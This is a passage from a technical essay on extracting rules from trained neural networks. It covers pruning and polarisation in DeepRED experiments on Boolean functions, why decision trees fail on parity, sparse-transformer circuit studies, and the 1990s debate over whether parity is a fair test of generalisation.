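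KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ / ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̂)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with ρ and ρ̂ treated as probabilities. It is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ. With ρ at 0.99 and natural logarithms, it is about 0.07 when a unit's average is 0.9, 0.31 at 0.7 and 0.64 at 0.5. The total error used in training is the ordinary error plus a number β times the sum of all the hidden units' penalties.

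The method raises β gradually, because a large value might ruin the network's answers and a small one might do nothing. β starts at zero and rises by 0.1 at a time, with 1,000 epochs of training after each increase. The process ends when the divergence falls below 0.01 or the accuracy drops. If the accuracy drops, the method restores the weights saved before the last increase. When González and colleagues combine polarisation with pruning, they polarise first, then prune with the penalty still in place at the last β that worked.

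Polarisation is supposed to let a single cut-off at zero determine whether each unit is on, so that "unit 8 is on" means the same thing in every rule. The penalty does not guarantee that a unit is useful, because a unit stuck at 0.99 on every input incurs no penalty but carries no information. The method therefore relies on the accuracy check to avoid freezing units the network needs.

### The experiment and the trade-off

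For the nineteen AND/OR formulas in the 2017 study, González and colleagues gave each random group of bits a 20 per cent chance of negation. They then simplified every formula and kept only the bits that remained. González calls this step crucial because pruning would otherwise have had an unfair advantage. It could have removed the irrelevant bits, which an ordinary tree might have included by mistake.

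Each network had three hidden layers. The first had twice as many units as there were input bits, the third had two units, and the second had the average of the two. A network for a six-bit function therefore had hidden layers of 12, 7 and 2 units. González and colleagues extracted rules from three versions of each trained network: the original, a pruned one, and one they had polarised and then pruned.

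They also added a clean-up step to DeepRED. After growing each tree, and again between rounds of substitution, the program tries deleting each rule in turn, dropping one of its conditions or merging it with another, and makes the best of these changes if it raises accuracy on the examples. González found that, with the full truth tables, the clean-up made the final rules more accurate in 123 of 293 cases and less accurate in 7. All the results below include it.

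Pruning alone removed between 86 and 98 per cent of the weights in the nineteen networks. These averages over the nineteen, worked out from González's figures, show what each kind of retraining did:

| Version of the network | Weights removed | Average distance of activations from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.71 |
| Pruned | 93% | 0.46 |
| Polarised, then pruned | 58% | 0.88 |

Pruning a network conflicts with polarising its hidden units, which means pushing their activations towards the ends of their range. Pruning left the activations closer to the middle than ordinary training had, and far fewer connections could be removed from polarised networks than from unpolarised ones. Among the polarised networks, too, more extreme activations went with less pruning. Only 26 per cent of the weights could be removed for an eight-bit function whose activations averaged 0.98 from zero,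 compared with 83 per cent for a twelve-bit function whose activations averaged 0.77 from zero.

González and colleagues attribute this to each remaining unit in a heavily pruned network doing more of the logic. For example, a unit that adds two bits can have a low, medium or high activation, and the next layer can get "at least one bit is 1" from one cut-off and "both bits are 1" from another. If the activation can only be low or high, the unit can express only one of these conditions, and the network needs another unit, with its own connections, for the other.

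Part of the fall to 0.46 may occur because the average includes units that pruning has disconnected from the rest of the network, so their activations no longer matter. But a separate test supports the earlier explanation. When González and colleagues allowed only zero as a cut-off, the rules from networks that they had pruned but not polarised became clearly less accurate, even with the whole truth table available. The restriction made no significant difference to the accuracy of rules from the original networks or from the polarised and pruned ones. However, under this restriction the method failed completely on one polarised network, for a twelve-bit function, where C4.5 found no useful split at zero.

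### One formula before and after

With the whole truth table and any cut-offs allowed, retraining did not noticeably change the accuracy of the final rules. DeepRED recovered almost every function to at least 95 per cent accuracy with or without retraining. However, the intermediate concepts were fewer and shorter after pruning. Polarised networks gave nearly the same improvement, which surprised González because they had kept many more connections.

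González and colleagues illustrate this with a function of six bits, x₀ to x₅:

(x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅)

It is 1 on 10 of the 64 possible inputs. DeepRED recovered it from both the original network and the polarised and pruned one, but described the first hidden layer very differently:

| Network | Condition on a first-layer unit | Meaning in terms of the bits |
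|---|---|---|
| Original | Unit 0 is at most −0.26 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| Original | Unit 6 is above 0.32 | NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅ |
| Original | Unit 7 is at most −0.65 | Five rules with 16 conditions |
| Original | Unit 8 is above 0.12 | Four rules with 12 conditions |
| Retrained | Unit 0 is at most −0.01 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| Retrained | Unit 5 is above −0.01 | x₂ AND NOT x₃ |
| Retrained | Unit 8 is above −0.01 | x₅ |
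| Retrained | Unit 8 is at most −0.01 | NOT x₅ |
| Retrained | Unit 9 is above −0.93 | NOT x₀ AND NOT x₄ |

In the original network, unit 6 covers the longer half of the formula by itself, and unit 0 covers "x₁ AND x₃". All that is missing is x₅. No unit represents it, so the rules for the next layer say that unit 0's condition must hold together with either unit 7's or unit 8's. Four of the nine rules for units 7 and 8 require x₁ or x₃ to be 0, which contradicts unit 0's condition, so they drop out during substitution. What remains is:

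- for unit 7, x₅ AND (NOT x₀ OR x₂ OR x₄)
- for unit 8, x₅ AND (NOT x₂ OR x₄)

The bracket for unit 7 is true if x₂ is 1, and the bracket for unit 8 is true if x₂ is 0, so together the two are equivalent to x₅. The network used 28 conditions to express a single bit, and a person reading its hidden units one at a time would be unlikely to notice.

In the retrained network, one unit gives x₅ directly, and the five concepts contain 8 conditions in total, compared with 35 before. Units 0 and 8 supply the first half of the formula, and units 5, 8 and 9 supply the second. Both halves go through the same unit in the second hidden layer. That unit's value is at or below −0.99 for one half and above 0.88 for the other, so it needs two cut-offs, and the network is not quite the set of on-off switches that polarisation was meant to produce.

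González chose this formula because several versions of the method had recovered it using very different hidden concepts, so the contrast is probably sharper than usual.

### Inputs that the extraction had not used

Simpler concepts should also generalise better, since a rule that uses two bits is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample than one that uses five. To test this, González and colleagues used cross-validation, extracting rules from part of each truth table and checking them on the rest. They compared the averaged results with those from C4.5 trained directly on the same rows, followed by the same clean-up step.

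The accuracies below are averages over the nineteen functions, again calculated from González's figures. The last two columns give the results of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the functions by the size of the difference in accuracy between two methods and is used to check whether the larger differences mostly favour one method. A Z above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Rows used | Original network | Pruned | Polarised and pruned | C4.5 | Z, pruned against C4.5 | Z, polarised and pruned against C4.5 |
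|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| 25% | 91.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.2% | 3.06 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 2.22 | 2.31 |

Extracting rules from the original networks brought no significant advantage over C4.5 at any of these sizes. The original networks had also learned the whole truth table, which C4.5 had not. DeepRED could in principle have used that knowledge, but it benefited from it reliably only after pruning.

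The advantage is clearest with a quarter of the rows. In that case, rules from the pruned networks also beat C4.5 on a simpler test that only counts wins, scoring 16 out of 20 with ties counted as half. On the nineteen functions other than parity, they did better on 13, worse on 2 and equally well on 4. The polarised and pruned networks won 14 of 19 comparisons on the same test. They still beat C4.5 when zero was the only cut-off (16 of 19, Z = 3.40), so one on-off description per unit was usually enough for these functions.

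The evidence is weaker with half the rows. González and colleagues' tests include parity, and leaving it out changes the three Z values for pruning alone to about 2.9, 2.9 and 2.0, the last of which is barely significant. The direct comparison with the original networks is also weaker, since pruned networks were significantly better only with 25 per cent of the rows (Z = 3.11), and polarised and pruned networks only with 10 per cent (Z = 2.07). With this many comparisons, one or two results near the significance threshold could be due to chance.

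Retraining did not make the final rules more accurate for every function. For the six-bit formula above, C4.5 was right on 67 per cent of the unseen inputs after training on a quarter of the rows, and DeepRED was right on 98 per cent with or without retraining, though retraining did make the hidden units easier to follow.

### Pruning for readability since 2017

Some later pruning methods don't require retraining. *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions* (Briscoe, Rague and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that looks for units whose output hardly varies. The method sums a unit's positive weights and its negative weights separately, which gives the highest and lowest totals the unit could receive. If the unit would be on at both extremes, or off at both, it is a constant, and the method adds its effect to the biases of the next layer. A looser version also treats a unit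 as constant if its activation can vary only a little. The method reduces the computation needed to translate the network into Boolean logic, but it can't isolate a condition that training has spread over several active units, as in the six-bit example.

The most ambitious recent version of the idea makes the network sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on Python code. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept a smaller share of the weights as training went on, and the sparsest models ended with only about one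 in a thousand.

They then pruned a second time to find the part of the model that does a particular job, which they call a circuit. They wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. The tasks include deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest group of nodes that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average activation. At the same level of performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

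Gao and colleagues found that freezing everything outside a circuit left task performance intact, while freezing only the circuit badly reduced performance. They worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

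The bracket circuit allowed a harder test because it could be used to predict the model's mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with too many. Both happened, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a tidy diagram because the explanation held for inputs that were not used to find it.

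The strength of the bracket circuit's signal represents the depth of the list, so an on-off description would lose that information. González and colleagues met the same problem in 2017. Gao and colleagues list features whose strength carries information among the limitations of their method. Another limitation is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability.

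They have also begun to address the objection that reshaping a network changes what one wanted to explain. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

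In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the difference was less consistent on the third. But the second round of pruning could also find circuits for things the model did not do. In a nonsense task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit for this task that had about 30 nodes and was more than 95 per cent accurate. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

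In another test the model read about two people and had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. C4.5 had the same problem with three rows of XOR. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required performance. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people were the same sex, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81 per cent in those cases.

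These failures are evidence against the method used to find circuits, but they do not show whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, though the researcher now suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With a small Boolean function, one could immediately detect this kind of shortcut by checking the complete truth table. A language model has no such table, so a circuit found on a narrow set of examples needs testing on different kinds of inputs.

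## What happened when the retrained network had learned parity

Parity had prompted the retraining methods. González and colleagues first tried to repeat, on trained networks, DeepRED's success with the hand-built one. They used backpropagation to train fully connected networks with the same layers as the hand-built network, in some cases on all 256 inputs. Rules extracted using part of the truth table were never right on more than half of the remaining inputs.

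In the main experiment, the parity network had the same design as the other nineteen networks, with hidden layers of 16, 9 and 2 units, and it learned all 256 inputs.

### A network that was hard to prune

Pruning removed far fewer connections from this network than from the others, with or without polarisation. The figures for the AND/OR functions are averages.

| Version of the network | Weights removed, parity | Weights removed, AND/OR functions | Distance of activations from zero, parity | Distance of activations from zero, AND/OR functions |
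|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pruned | 63% | 93% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Polarised, then pruned | 34% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The full network has 294 connections, so pruning left about 109. The hand-built network computes parity with only 44. Its design also fits into three hidden layers if connections from each block's "both" and "neither" units replace the block's separate XOR unit. This version has hidden layers of 8, 4 and 2 units and still has 44 connections, so it would fit inside the 16-9-2 network with 85 per cent of the connections removed.

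Pruning stopped well short of this, probably because it starts from the arrangement that training produced and changes one connection at a time. Reaching a very different arrangement could require several changes, with the network getting many inputs wrong until all of them were made.

### Rules from all 256 inputs

González tried 30 ways of extracting rules from the complete table, combining the three versions of the network with five ways of choosing cut-offs for the hidden units, each with and without the clean-up step. Each run was limited to 24 hours and 5,000 megabytes of memory.

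Six runs timed out, all during substitution. Four were on the original network and two on the polarised and pruned one. All ten runs on the network that was only pruned finished. Large first-layer concepts would explain the timeouts. Suppose a rule has conditions on four first-layer units, and each condition has 30 rules of its own. Substitution then has to form 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations before it can delete the contradictory ones.

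Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later removed this obstacle. They proved that the running time of ECLAIRE, with C5.0 trees, grows linearly with the network's depth and width and cubically with the number of examples. But most of the parity runs that finished also failed, so time was not the main problem.

Of the 24 finished runs, González counts only two as acceptable reconstructions, both from pruned networks. The better one let C4.5 choose the cut-offs and skipped the clean-up. Its rules were right on 90.2 per cent of the inputs, with 25 of the 256 wrong. The other run grouped each hidden unit's activations into clusters and allowed cut-offs only between clusters. Its rules were right on 80.1 per cent, with 51 wrong. Every row of the truth table was available when the rules were extracted, so unseen inputs do not explain the errors.

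The clean-up had helped with most of the other functions, but it made the rules for parity less accurate, possibly because it improves each rule set separately. The rules for "unit 3 is on" and "unit 3 is off" start out as exact opposites, but after the clean-up an input may satisfy both or neither. The combined rules may therefore be less accurate even if each set is more accurate.

### How small errors add up

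The intermediate concepts appear much more accurate than the final rules. González measured how often each concept agreed with the hidden unit it described. The average was above 98 per cent in every layer except the first hidden layer, where it was 92.8 per cent. González attributes the poor final rules to different concepts being wrong on different inputs, so that substitution combined their mistakes.

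Errors in first-layer concepts can quickly lower the accuracy of the final answer. If the answer depends on k concepts, each independently wrong on 7.2 per cent of inputs, and each mistake reverses the answer, so that two mistakes cancel out, then the final accuracy is (1 + 0.856ᵏ) / 2. Here 0.856 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones for a single concept.

| First-layer concepts used | Inputs on which all of them are right | Accuracy of the final answer |
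|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| 16 | 30.3% | 54.2% |

With 16 concepts, the final answer is only slightly more accurate than guessing, even though each concept is right more than nine times in ten. This is only a rough model, because the real errors were not fully independent and some would not have changed the answer. Still, it suggests why the AND/OR functions were less affected. A mistake about B doesn't change the result of "A OR B" when A is true, whereas a mistake about either A or B alone always changes the result of "A XOR B".

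### Why a greedy tree stalls on parity

The information gain of a test is the fall in entropy, which measures how mixed a group of examples is. If a share p of the group has the answer 1, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. The complete table for eight-bit parity has 128 odd and 128 even inputs, so its entropy is 1. A test on any bit divides it into two groups of 128, each with 64 odd and 64 even inputs. The entropy of both groups is also 1, and the gain is

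1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.

C4.5 therefore stops before testing any bit. Forcing it to test one would not help, because the inputs in each resulting group still vary in the other seven bits, and their answers are the parity of those seven bits or its opposite. The gain stays at zero until seven bits have been tested, which leaves pairs of inputs that the eighth test separates.

Changing the impurity measure would make no difference either. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) shows this with the parity of two bits among any number of others. Every possible test has zero gain under any measure, because both groups it produces have the same mixture of answers as the whole table.

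González suggests that something similar happens when C4.5 describes first-layer units in terms of the input bits. González gives the example of a hidden unit whose condition holds for only one of the four combinations of two bits, and says C4.5 could not find a first test for it. But that condition is an AND, and testing either bit has a gain of about 0.31. A complete stall is impossible here when the whole table is available, because a first-layer unit adds up weighted bits, so changing a particular bit from 0 to 1 always moves the total in the same direction. If that bit ever affects whether the unit is above a cut-off, the condition must hold more often for one value of the bit than for the other, so a test on it has a positive gain.

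The first-layer errors more likely come from the rules for when to stop growing a tree. González and colleagues set C4.5 to stop when a group contained less than 1 per cent of the examples. With 256 examples, a group of two is too small to split. After seven tests, the two remaining inputs differ only in the eighth bit. If the hidden unit is on for one and off for the other, the tree misclassifies one of them.

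For a unit that comes on when at least four of the eight bits are 1, this happens whenever exactly three of the seven tested bits are 1. There are 35 such combinations, so the tree is right on 221 of the 256 inputs, or 86.3 per cent. The average accuracy over all eight units of a counting network would be 93.75 per cent, close to the 92.8 per cent González measured. However, the trained units were not necessarily counters, and the match may be partly a coincidence.

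This would also explain why pruning helped. In the two best runs, the first-layer concepts were 100 per cent accurate, which González attributes to each first-layer unit having connections from only a few inputs. A unit with three inputs, for example, has eight possible input combinations, each covering 32 rows of the table. C4.5 can separate all eight long before the groups become too small to split. The errors that remained in the final rules must have come from the deeper layers or from the pruned network, which was allowed to get two of the 256 rows wrong.

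### Rules from part of the table

González and colleagues then extracted rules from part of the truth table and tested them on the rest, as they had for the other functions. The table gives the rules' accuracy on the unseen inputs when C4.5 could choose any cut-off for the hidden units.

| Rows used for extraction | Original network | Pruned | Polarised and pruned | C4.5 without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
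| 10% | 46.1% | 45.7% | 46.1% | 46.7% |
| 25% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| 50% | 32.8% | 38.3% | 32.0% | 28.9% |

Every figure is below 50 per cent, so reversing all the rules' answers would have given better accuracy. Every column also falls as the number of rows used for extraction increases. González reports that more data lowered the accuracy on parity but generally raised it for the other functions.

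Limiting the cut-offs did not solve the problem. With half the rows, the best variant got 51 of the 128 unseen inputs right (39.8 per cent). It used the pruned network with a single cut-off per hidden unit, which a separate procedure had chosen before C4.5 grew the trees. Pruning helped somewhat, since C4.5 without the network got only 37 right, but guessing would have got about 64.

### Why more rows made the rules worse

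A method that had learned nothing about parity would probably score 50 per cent. One that reliably scores lower must be using some information about the unseen inputs in the wrong way. With parity, this happens because a decision tree labels each leaf, the group of examples at the end of a branch, with the answer that most of those examples have.

In the simplest case, C4.5 grew a tree from three rows of XOR, and the tree was wrong on the fourth. This happens whichever row is left out. The label of the leaf that the missing row falls into is determined by the row's neighbours, which differ from it in one bit and so have the opposite answer.

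With three bits, suppose that the missing input is 111, which is odd. The group it would belong to shrinks with each test:

| Bits tested | Examples in the same group as 111 | Odd | Even | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | 3 | 4 | Even |
| Bit 1 | 100, 101, 110 | 1 | 2 | Even |
| Bits 1 and 2 | 110 | 0 | 1 | Even |

In the complete table, each of these groups would contain equal numbers of odd and even inputs. Removing 111 leaves one more even input than odd, so the majority is even and the tree gets 111 wrong wherever it stops splitting.

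The missing row also lets C4.5 start growing a tree, because with seven rows a test on any bit has a gain of about 0.02. Suppose C4.5 tests bit 1 first. The four rows where bit 1 is 0 are all present and form a complete XOR table, so C4.5 finds no gain and stops. Among the three rows where bit 1 is 1, a test on bit 2 has a gain of about 0.25. The missing row is the only source of gain, so C4.5 grows the tree towards the missing input and then gives that input the wrong label.

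The argument extends to any number of missing inputs. An unseen input's path through the tree must leave at least one bit untested, because a path that tested all eight bits would lead to a leaf for that input alone, and C4.5 only creates branches that contain examples. Flipping an untested bit gives an input with the opposite parity that reaches the same leaf and gets the same answer.

- If the partner was among the examples and the tree gets its examples right, the answer is right for the partner and wrong for the unseen input.
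- If the partner was also unseen, the answer is right for exactly one of the two.

An unseen input therefore has no chance of being right in one case and an even chance in the other. If a share f of the table was used as examples, roughly the same share of unseen inputs will have a partner among them. The expected accuracy on unseen inputs is then about

f × 0 + (1 − f) × ½ = (1 − f) / 2.

The formula gives 45 per cent with a tenth of the rows, 37.5 per cent with a quarter and 25 per cent with half, while C4.5 scored 46.7, 39.1 and 28.9 per cent. C4.5 probably did slightly better because it sometimes stopped, for lack of gain, before fitting all its examples.

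A tree that misclassifies some of its training examples still cannot exceed 50 per cent accuracy on unseen inputs. A leaf whose path leaves a bit untested covers equal numbers of odd and even inputs. If most of the training examples at that leaf are odd, the tree labels every input there odd, but at least half of the unseen ones are even.

This proof applies to trees grown directly from the input bits. DeepRED can avoid the problem by learning concepts that each depend on only a few bits, as it did on the hand-built network. When the concepts depend on most of the bits, the tree for each hidden unit is likely to give an unseen input the unit's value on a neighbouring example. If enough trees do this, the combined rules will return the neighbour's answer, which is wrong. That would explain why the results for the original network are so close to those for C4.5, and why the pruned network did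 a little better with half the rows.

### How the researchers explained the failure

González and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting in the first layer. In their early experiments, most of the logic ended up in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer. Those rules used most of the input bits and fitted the particular examples available. González adds that they changed greatly from one set of examples to another. Pruning was meant to prevent this and raised accuracy slightly, but the researchers concede that it did not solve the problem, and they leave parity for future work.

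González also thinks that C4.5 is unlikely to stall completely on real data, since at least one test would probably have some small gain. That is true, but a small gain can mislead the search, as the missing rows show. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves a related result for data in which the answer almost always follows the parity of some bits, while other bits are weakly related to the answer. A greedy tree uses all its permitted tests on the weakly related bits and is right only about half the time.

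Irrelevant bits can have the same effect by chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that when a two-bit XOR is hidden among many other bits, any greedy tree will have a large expected error unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of bits. Each test roughly halves the examples, so a path runs out of them after a few tests. Since neither relevant bit stands out, the path usually won't have tested either one.

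Recent tree-growing programs look further ahead, but not necessarily far enough for parity. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evaluates each possible first test by growing a greedy tree below it. The method is guaranteed to find the best tree with two levels of tests, so it would solve two-bit XOR. On the complete table for eight-bit parity, however, the greedy tree below the first test would have to solve seven-bit parity, where again no single test gives any gain.

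González's criticism of rule extraction in the thesis is harsher than the criticism in the paper. González reports that networks trained on most of the parity table could predict much of the rest, so they seemed to form useful hidden features naturally. González calls the difficulty of extracting those features "a considerable weakness of the rule extraction approaches".

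## The case that parity is an unfair test of generalisation

Rules extracted using half of the parity table got most of the other half wrong. This may not be the fault of the extraction method or the network, because half a parity table may give no grounds for predicting the rest. Cognitive scientists argued about this between 1995 and 1998. They were discussing learning from examples rather than rule extraction, but the same objection applies to any test that withholds rows of the table.

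### Thornton's missing rows

By the mid-1990s parity was regarded as a problem that backpropagation could solve. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, objected that researchers had usually trained their networks on the complete truth table, which left no rows for testing generalisation. Thornton withheld one randomly chosen row of the 16 in four-bit parity and trained networks with one hidden layer on the other 15. The hidden layer had between 3 and 80 units, and for each size Thornton collected 20 runs in which the network had learned the 15 rows almost perfectly. The networks performed poorly on the missing row at every size, and tended to do much worse than guessing.

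C4.5 did no better. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, reports that it got the missing row wrong whichever of the table's 16 rows was removed. Thornton blames the majority among the remaining rows, which favours the wrong output. The same imbalance accounts for González's below-chance results.

Thornton expected two excuses for these failures. One was that nobody could generalise from an incomplete parity table, which seemed hard to maintain when only one row was missing. The other was that parity is a mathematical curiosity. Thornton's answer to that was a table about people and computers, with "yes" for the statements that are plausible:

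| | Heat | Moisture | Electricity | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person consumes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Person dislikes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Computer consumes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Computer dislikes | yes | yes | no | no |

Most people would find the pattern obvious. Yet, as in parity, no single value helps predict whether a statement is true, because half the statements about people are true, and the same holds for dislikes and for heat. Thornton calls such a table statistically neutral. When Thornton withheld four of the 16 statements, ID3, the predecessor of C4.5, got all four wrong. With one statement withheld at a time, C4.5 was again wrong in all 16 cases, and backpropagation did about as well as guessing.

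This table is easier than parity in one respect, however. The columns for heat and moisture are identical, and so are those for electricity and silicon. If "person dislikes moisture" is missing, a learner that has detected the similarity between heat and moisture can copy the answer from "person dislikes heat". No two bits in parity allow this shortcut. Thornton also found that backpropagation reliably filled in the missing statement with only two hidden units when each value had its own input (one for heat, one for moisture and so on). The shortcut probably explains this result, because a network with separate inputs can give heat and moisture the same weights. The same change of format did not help with four-bit parity.

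Thornton also concedes that rules about relations between inputs do not always produce neutral tables. In one 13-row example, the output is the difference between two numbers. The output is 1 in 38 per cent of the rows, but in 67 per cent of those where the second number is 1. A learner can use such an association if it comes from the problem's encoding, because it will also hold in the unseen rows. An association that comes only from removing rows will mislead, and in parity every association is of this kind.

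### Two kinds of regularity

Thornton had worked out the theory behind these experiments with the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, distinguish regularities by where they show up. A type-1 regularity is visible in the frequencies of the data as given: some input value, or combination of values, goes with one output more often than chance would predict. A type-2 regularity appears only in the frequencies of a recoded version of the data. They illustrate this with six examples, shown here with the recoding in the last column:

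| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Difference between x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output, because each of its values occurs once with output 0 and once with output 1. Knowing x₂ alone helps a little, because the output is 1 in two of the three rows where x₂ is 2, and in one of the three where x₂ is 1. The difference between x₁ and x₂ fully determines the output, which is 1 when the difference is 1 and 0 otherwise.

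Parity is what Clark and Thornton call a pure type-2 problem. Its complete table has no type-1 regularity at all, but if one recodes each row as the number of 1s it contains, the answer follows at once. The trouble is finding the recoding. A learner can list the frequencies in a table, but any computer program that transforms the inputs is a possible recoding, and there is no end of those. Clark and Thornton report that backpropagation typically learned 12 of 16 parity rows quickly and then mishandled the other four. (They describe the rows as three-bit parity, but it is the four-bit table that has 16.)

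Their remedy was to learn in stages. Each stage solves an easier problem and produces a new variable for the next stage, so that a type-2 problem becomes a series of type-1 problems. The hand-built parity network has this form, since each of its blocks turns two values into one. But a learner that receives only the final answers would have trouble finding the stages, so someone would have to teach it the intermediate steps. Suppose it takes the right first step and replaces bits 1 and 2 with their XOR. It now has a seven-bit parity problem, which is just as neutral as the eight-bit one, so nothing in the frequencies indicates that the step was a good one.

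### Damper's objection

Clark and Thornton (1997) brought the argument to a wider audience with *Trading spaces*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints replies next to its main articles. In *Parity is not a generalisation problem*, Damper (1997) accepted that backpropagation fails on incomplete parity tables but denied that this shows anything about backpropagation or about learning in general.

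If one row of the four-bit table is missing, two functions fit the other 15 rows, parity and parity with the missing row's output flipped. The examples fit both equally well, so a learner that chooses the second has not overlooked any evidence. If half of the eight-bit table is missing, 2¹²⁸ functions fit the remaining rows. Averaged over all of these functions, any way of filling in the missing rows is right exactly half the time. A learner can do better only if it starts with a preference for some functions over others and that preference happens to suit the function the experimenter has in mind.

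Clark and Thornton held their position, and the journal published another exchange. In *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), Damper calls the idea of a parity-generalisation task "oxymoronic". He argues that different learning algorithms fail in different ways and that backpropagation has no special status among them. In his view, one of them might produce the intended function, but only by luck. Thornton and Clark replied in *Reading the generalizer's mind* (1998) that Damper's arguments allow other conclusions.

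The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Damper wrote that uninformed learners will not discover type-2 regularities except by luck. Clark and Thornton had said in 1993 that the difficulty would arise for any algorithm without built-in knowledge of its subject. They disagreed about whether this matters. Clark and Thornton thought that type-2 problems were common in ordinary life, even in simple robotics, and that any creature or machine that copes with the world must therefore have some way of recoding what it perceives. Damper thought the parity experiments showed only that an experimenter can choose a function the learner was not set up to learn.

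Damper is right that the seen rows do not logically determine the unseen ones. But this is also true of the AND/OR functions in the 2017 study, where C4.5 correctly predicted 90 per cent of the unseen outputs after training on a quarter of the table. If missing rows made parity unfair, they would make every test of generalisation unfair. The two cases differ because C4.5's inductive bias suits AND/OR functions and not parity.

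The failures still show which functions a learner favours, though they cannot show that favouring them is a mistake. Random guessing would have one chance in 65,536 of getting all 16 of Thornton's missing rows wrong. C4.5 got them all wrong because it prefers functions that give similar inputs the same answer. A learner with the opposite preference, which always contradicted the majority of a row's neighbours, would fill in all 16 parity rows correctly, but it would get all 16 wrong for a function as simple as "bit 1 is 1".

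Which function counts as simplest depends on the language used to describe it. Parity is simpler than parity with an exception when both are described in English, but more complex when both are written as rule sets. Four-bit parity needs eight rules with 32 conditions, while the shortest rule set that fits any 15 of its rows has 28 conditions and gets the remaining row wrong. Saying that a good learner should choose the simplest function that fits is therefore another way of stating a preference.

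### A learner that expects a parity

Changing the preference changes the result completely. Suppose a learner assumes that the answer is the parity of some of the bits but does not know which. Let s₁ be 1 if bit 1 counts towards the answer and 0 if it does not, and define s₂, s₃ and s₄ in the same way. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Four examples are enough for four-bit parity:

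| Input | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ = 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | s₄ = 1 |

The last equation gives s₄ = 1, the third then gives s₃ = 1, and continuing up the table gives s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 1, so all four bits count. The learner can now predict the other twelve rows correctly, whereas C4.5, given fifteen rows, could not predict the sixteenth. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, and the number of operations it needs grows only as a small power of the number of bits.

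Random examples are sometimes implied by earlier ones, so identifying a parity of n bits usually takes slightly more than n of them. Eight random examples determine an eight-bit parity about 29 per cent of the time, and eighteen do so about 99.9 per cent of the time. González's smallest sample, a tenth of the table, had about 26 rows, which was almost certainly enough for a learner restricted to parity functions to identify the right one.

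Such a learner can also test its assumption. Once eight independent equations have fixed the subset, each of the remaining 18 or so rows is a check. If the answers were random, the chance that all 18 would agree with the parity would be about one in 260,000. Damper could still reply that the unseen rows might break the pattern, but that risk applies to unseen observations in any science.

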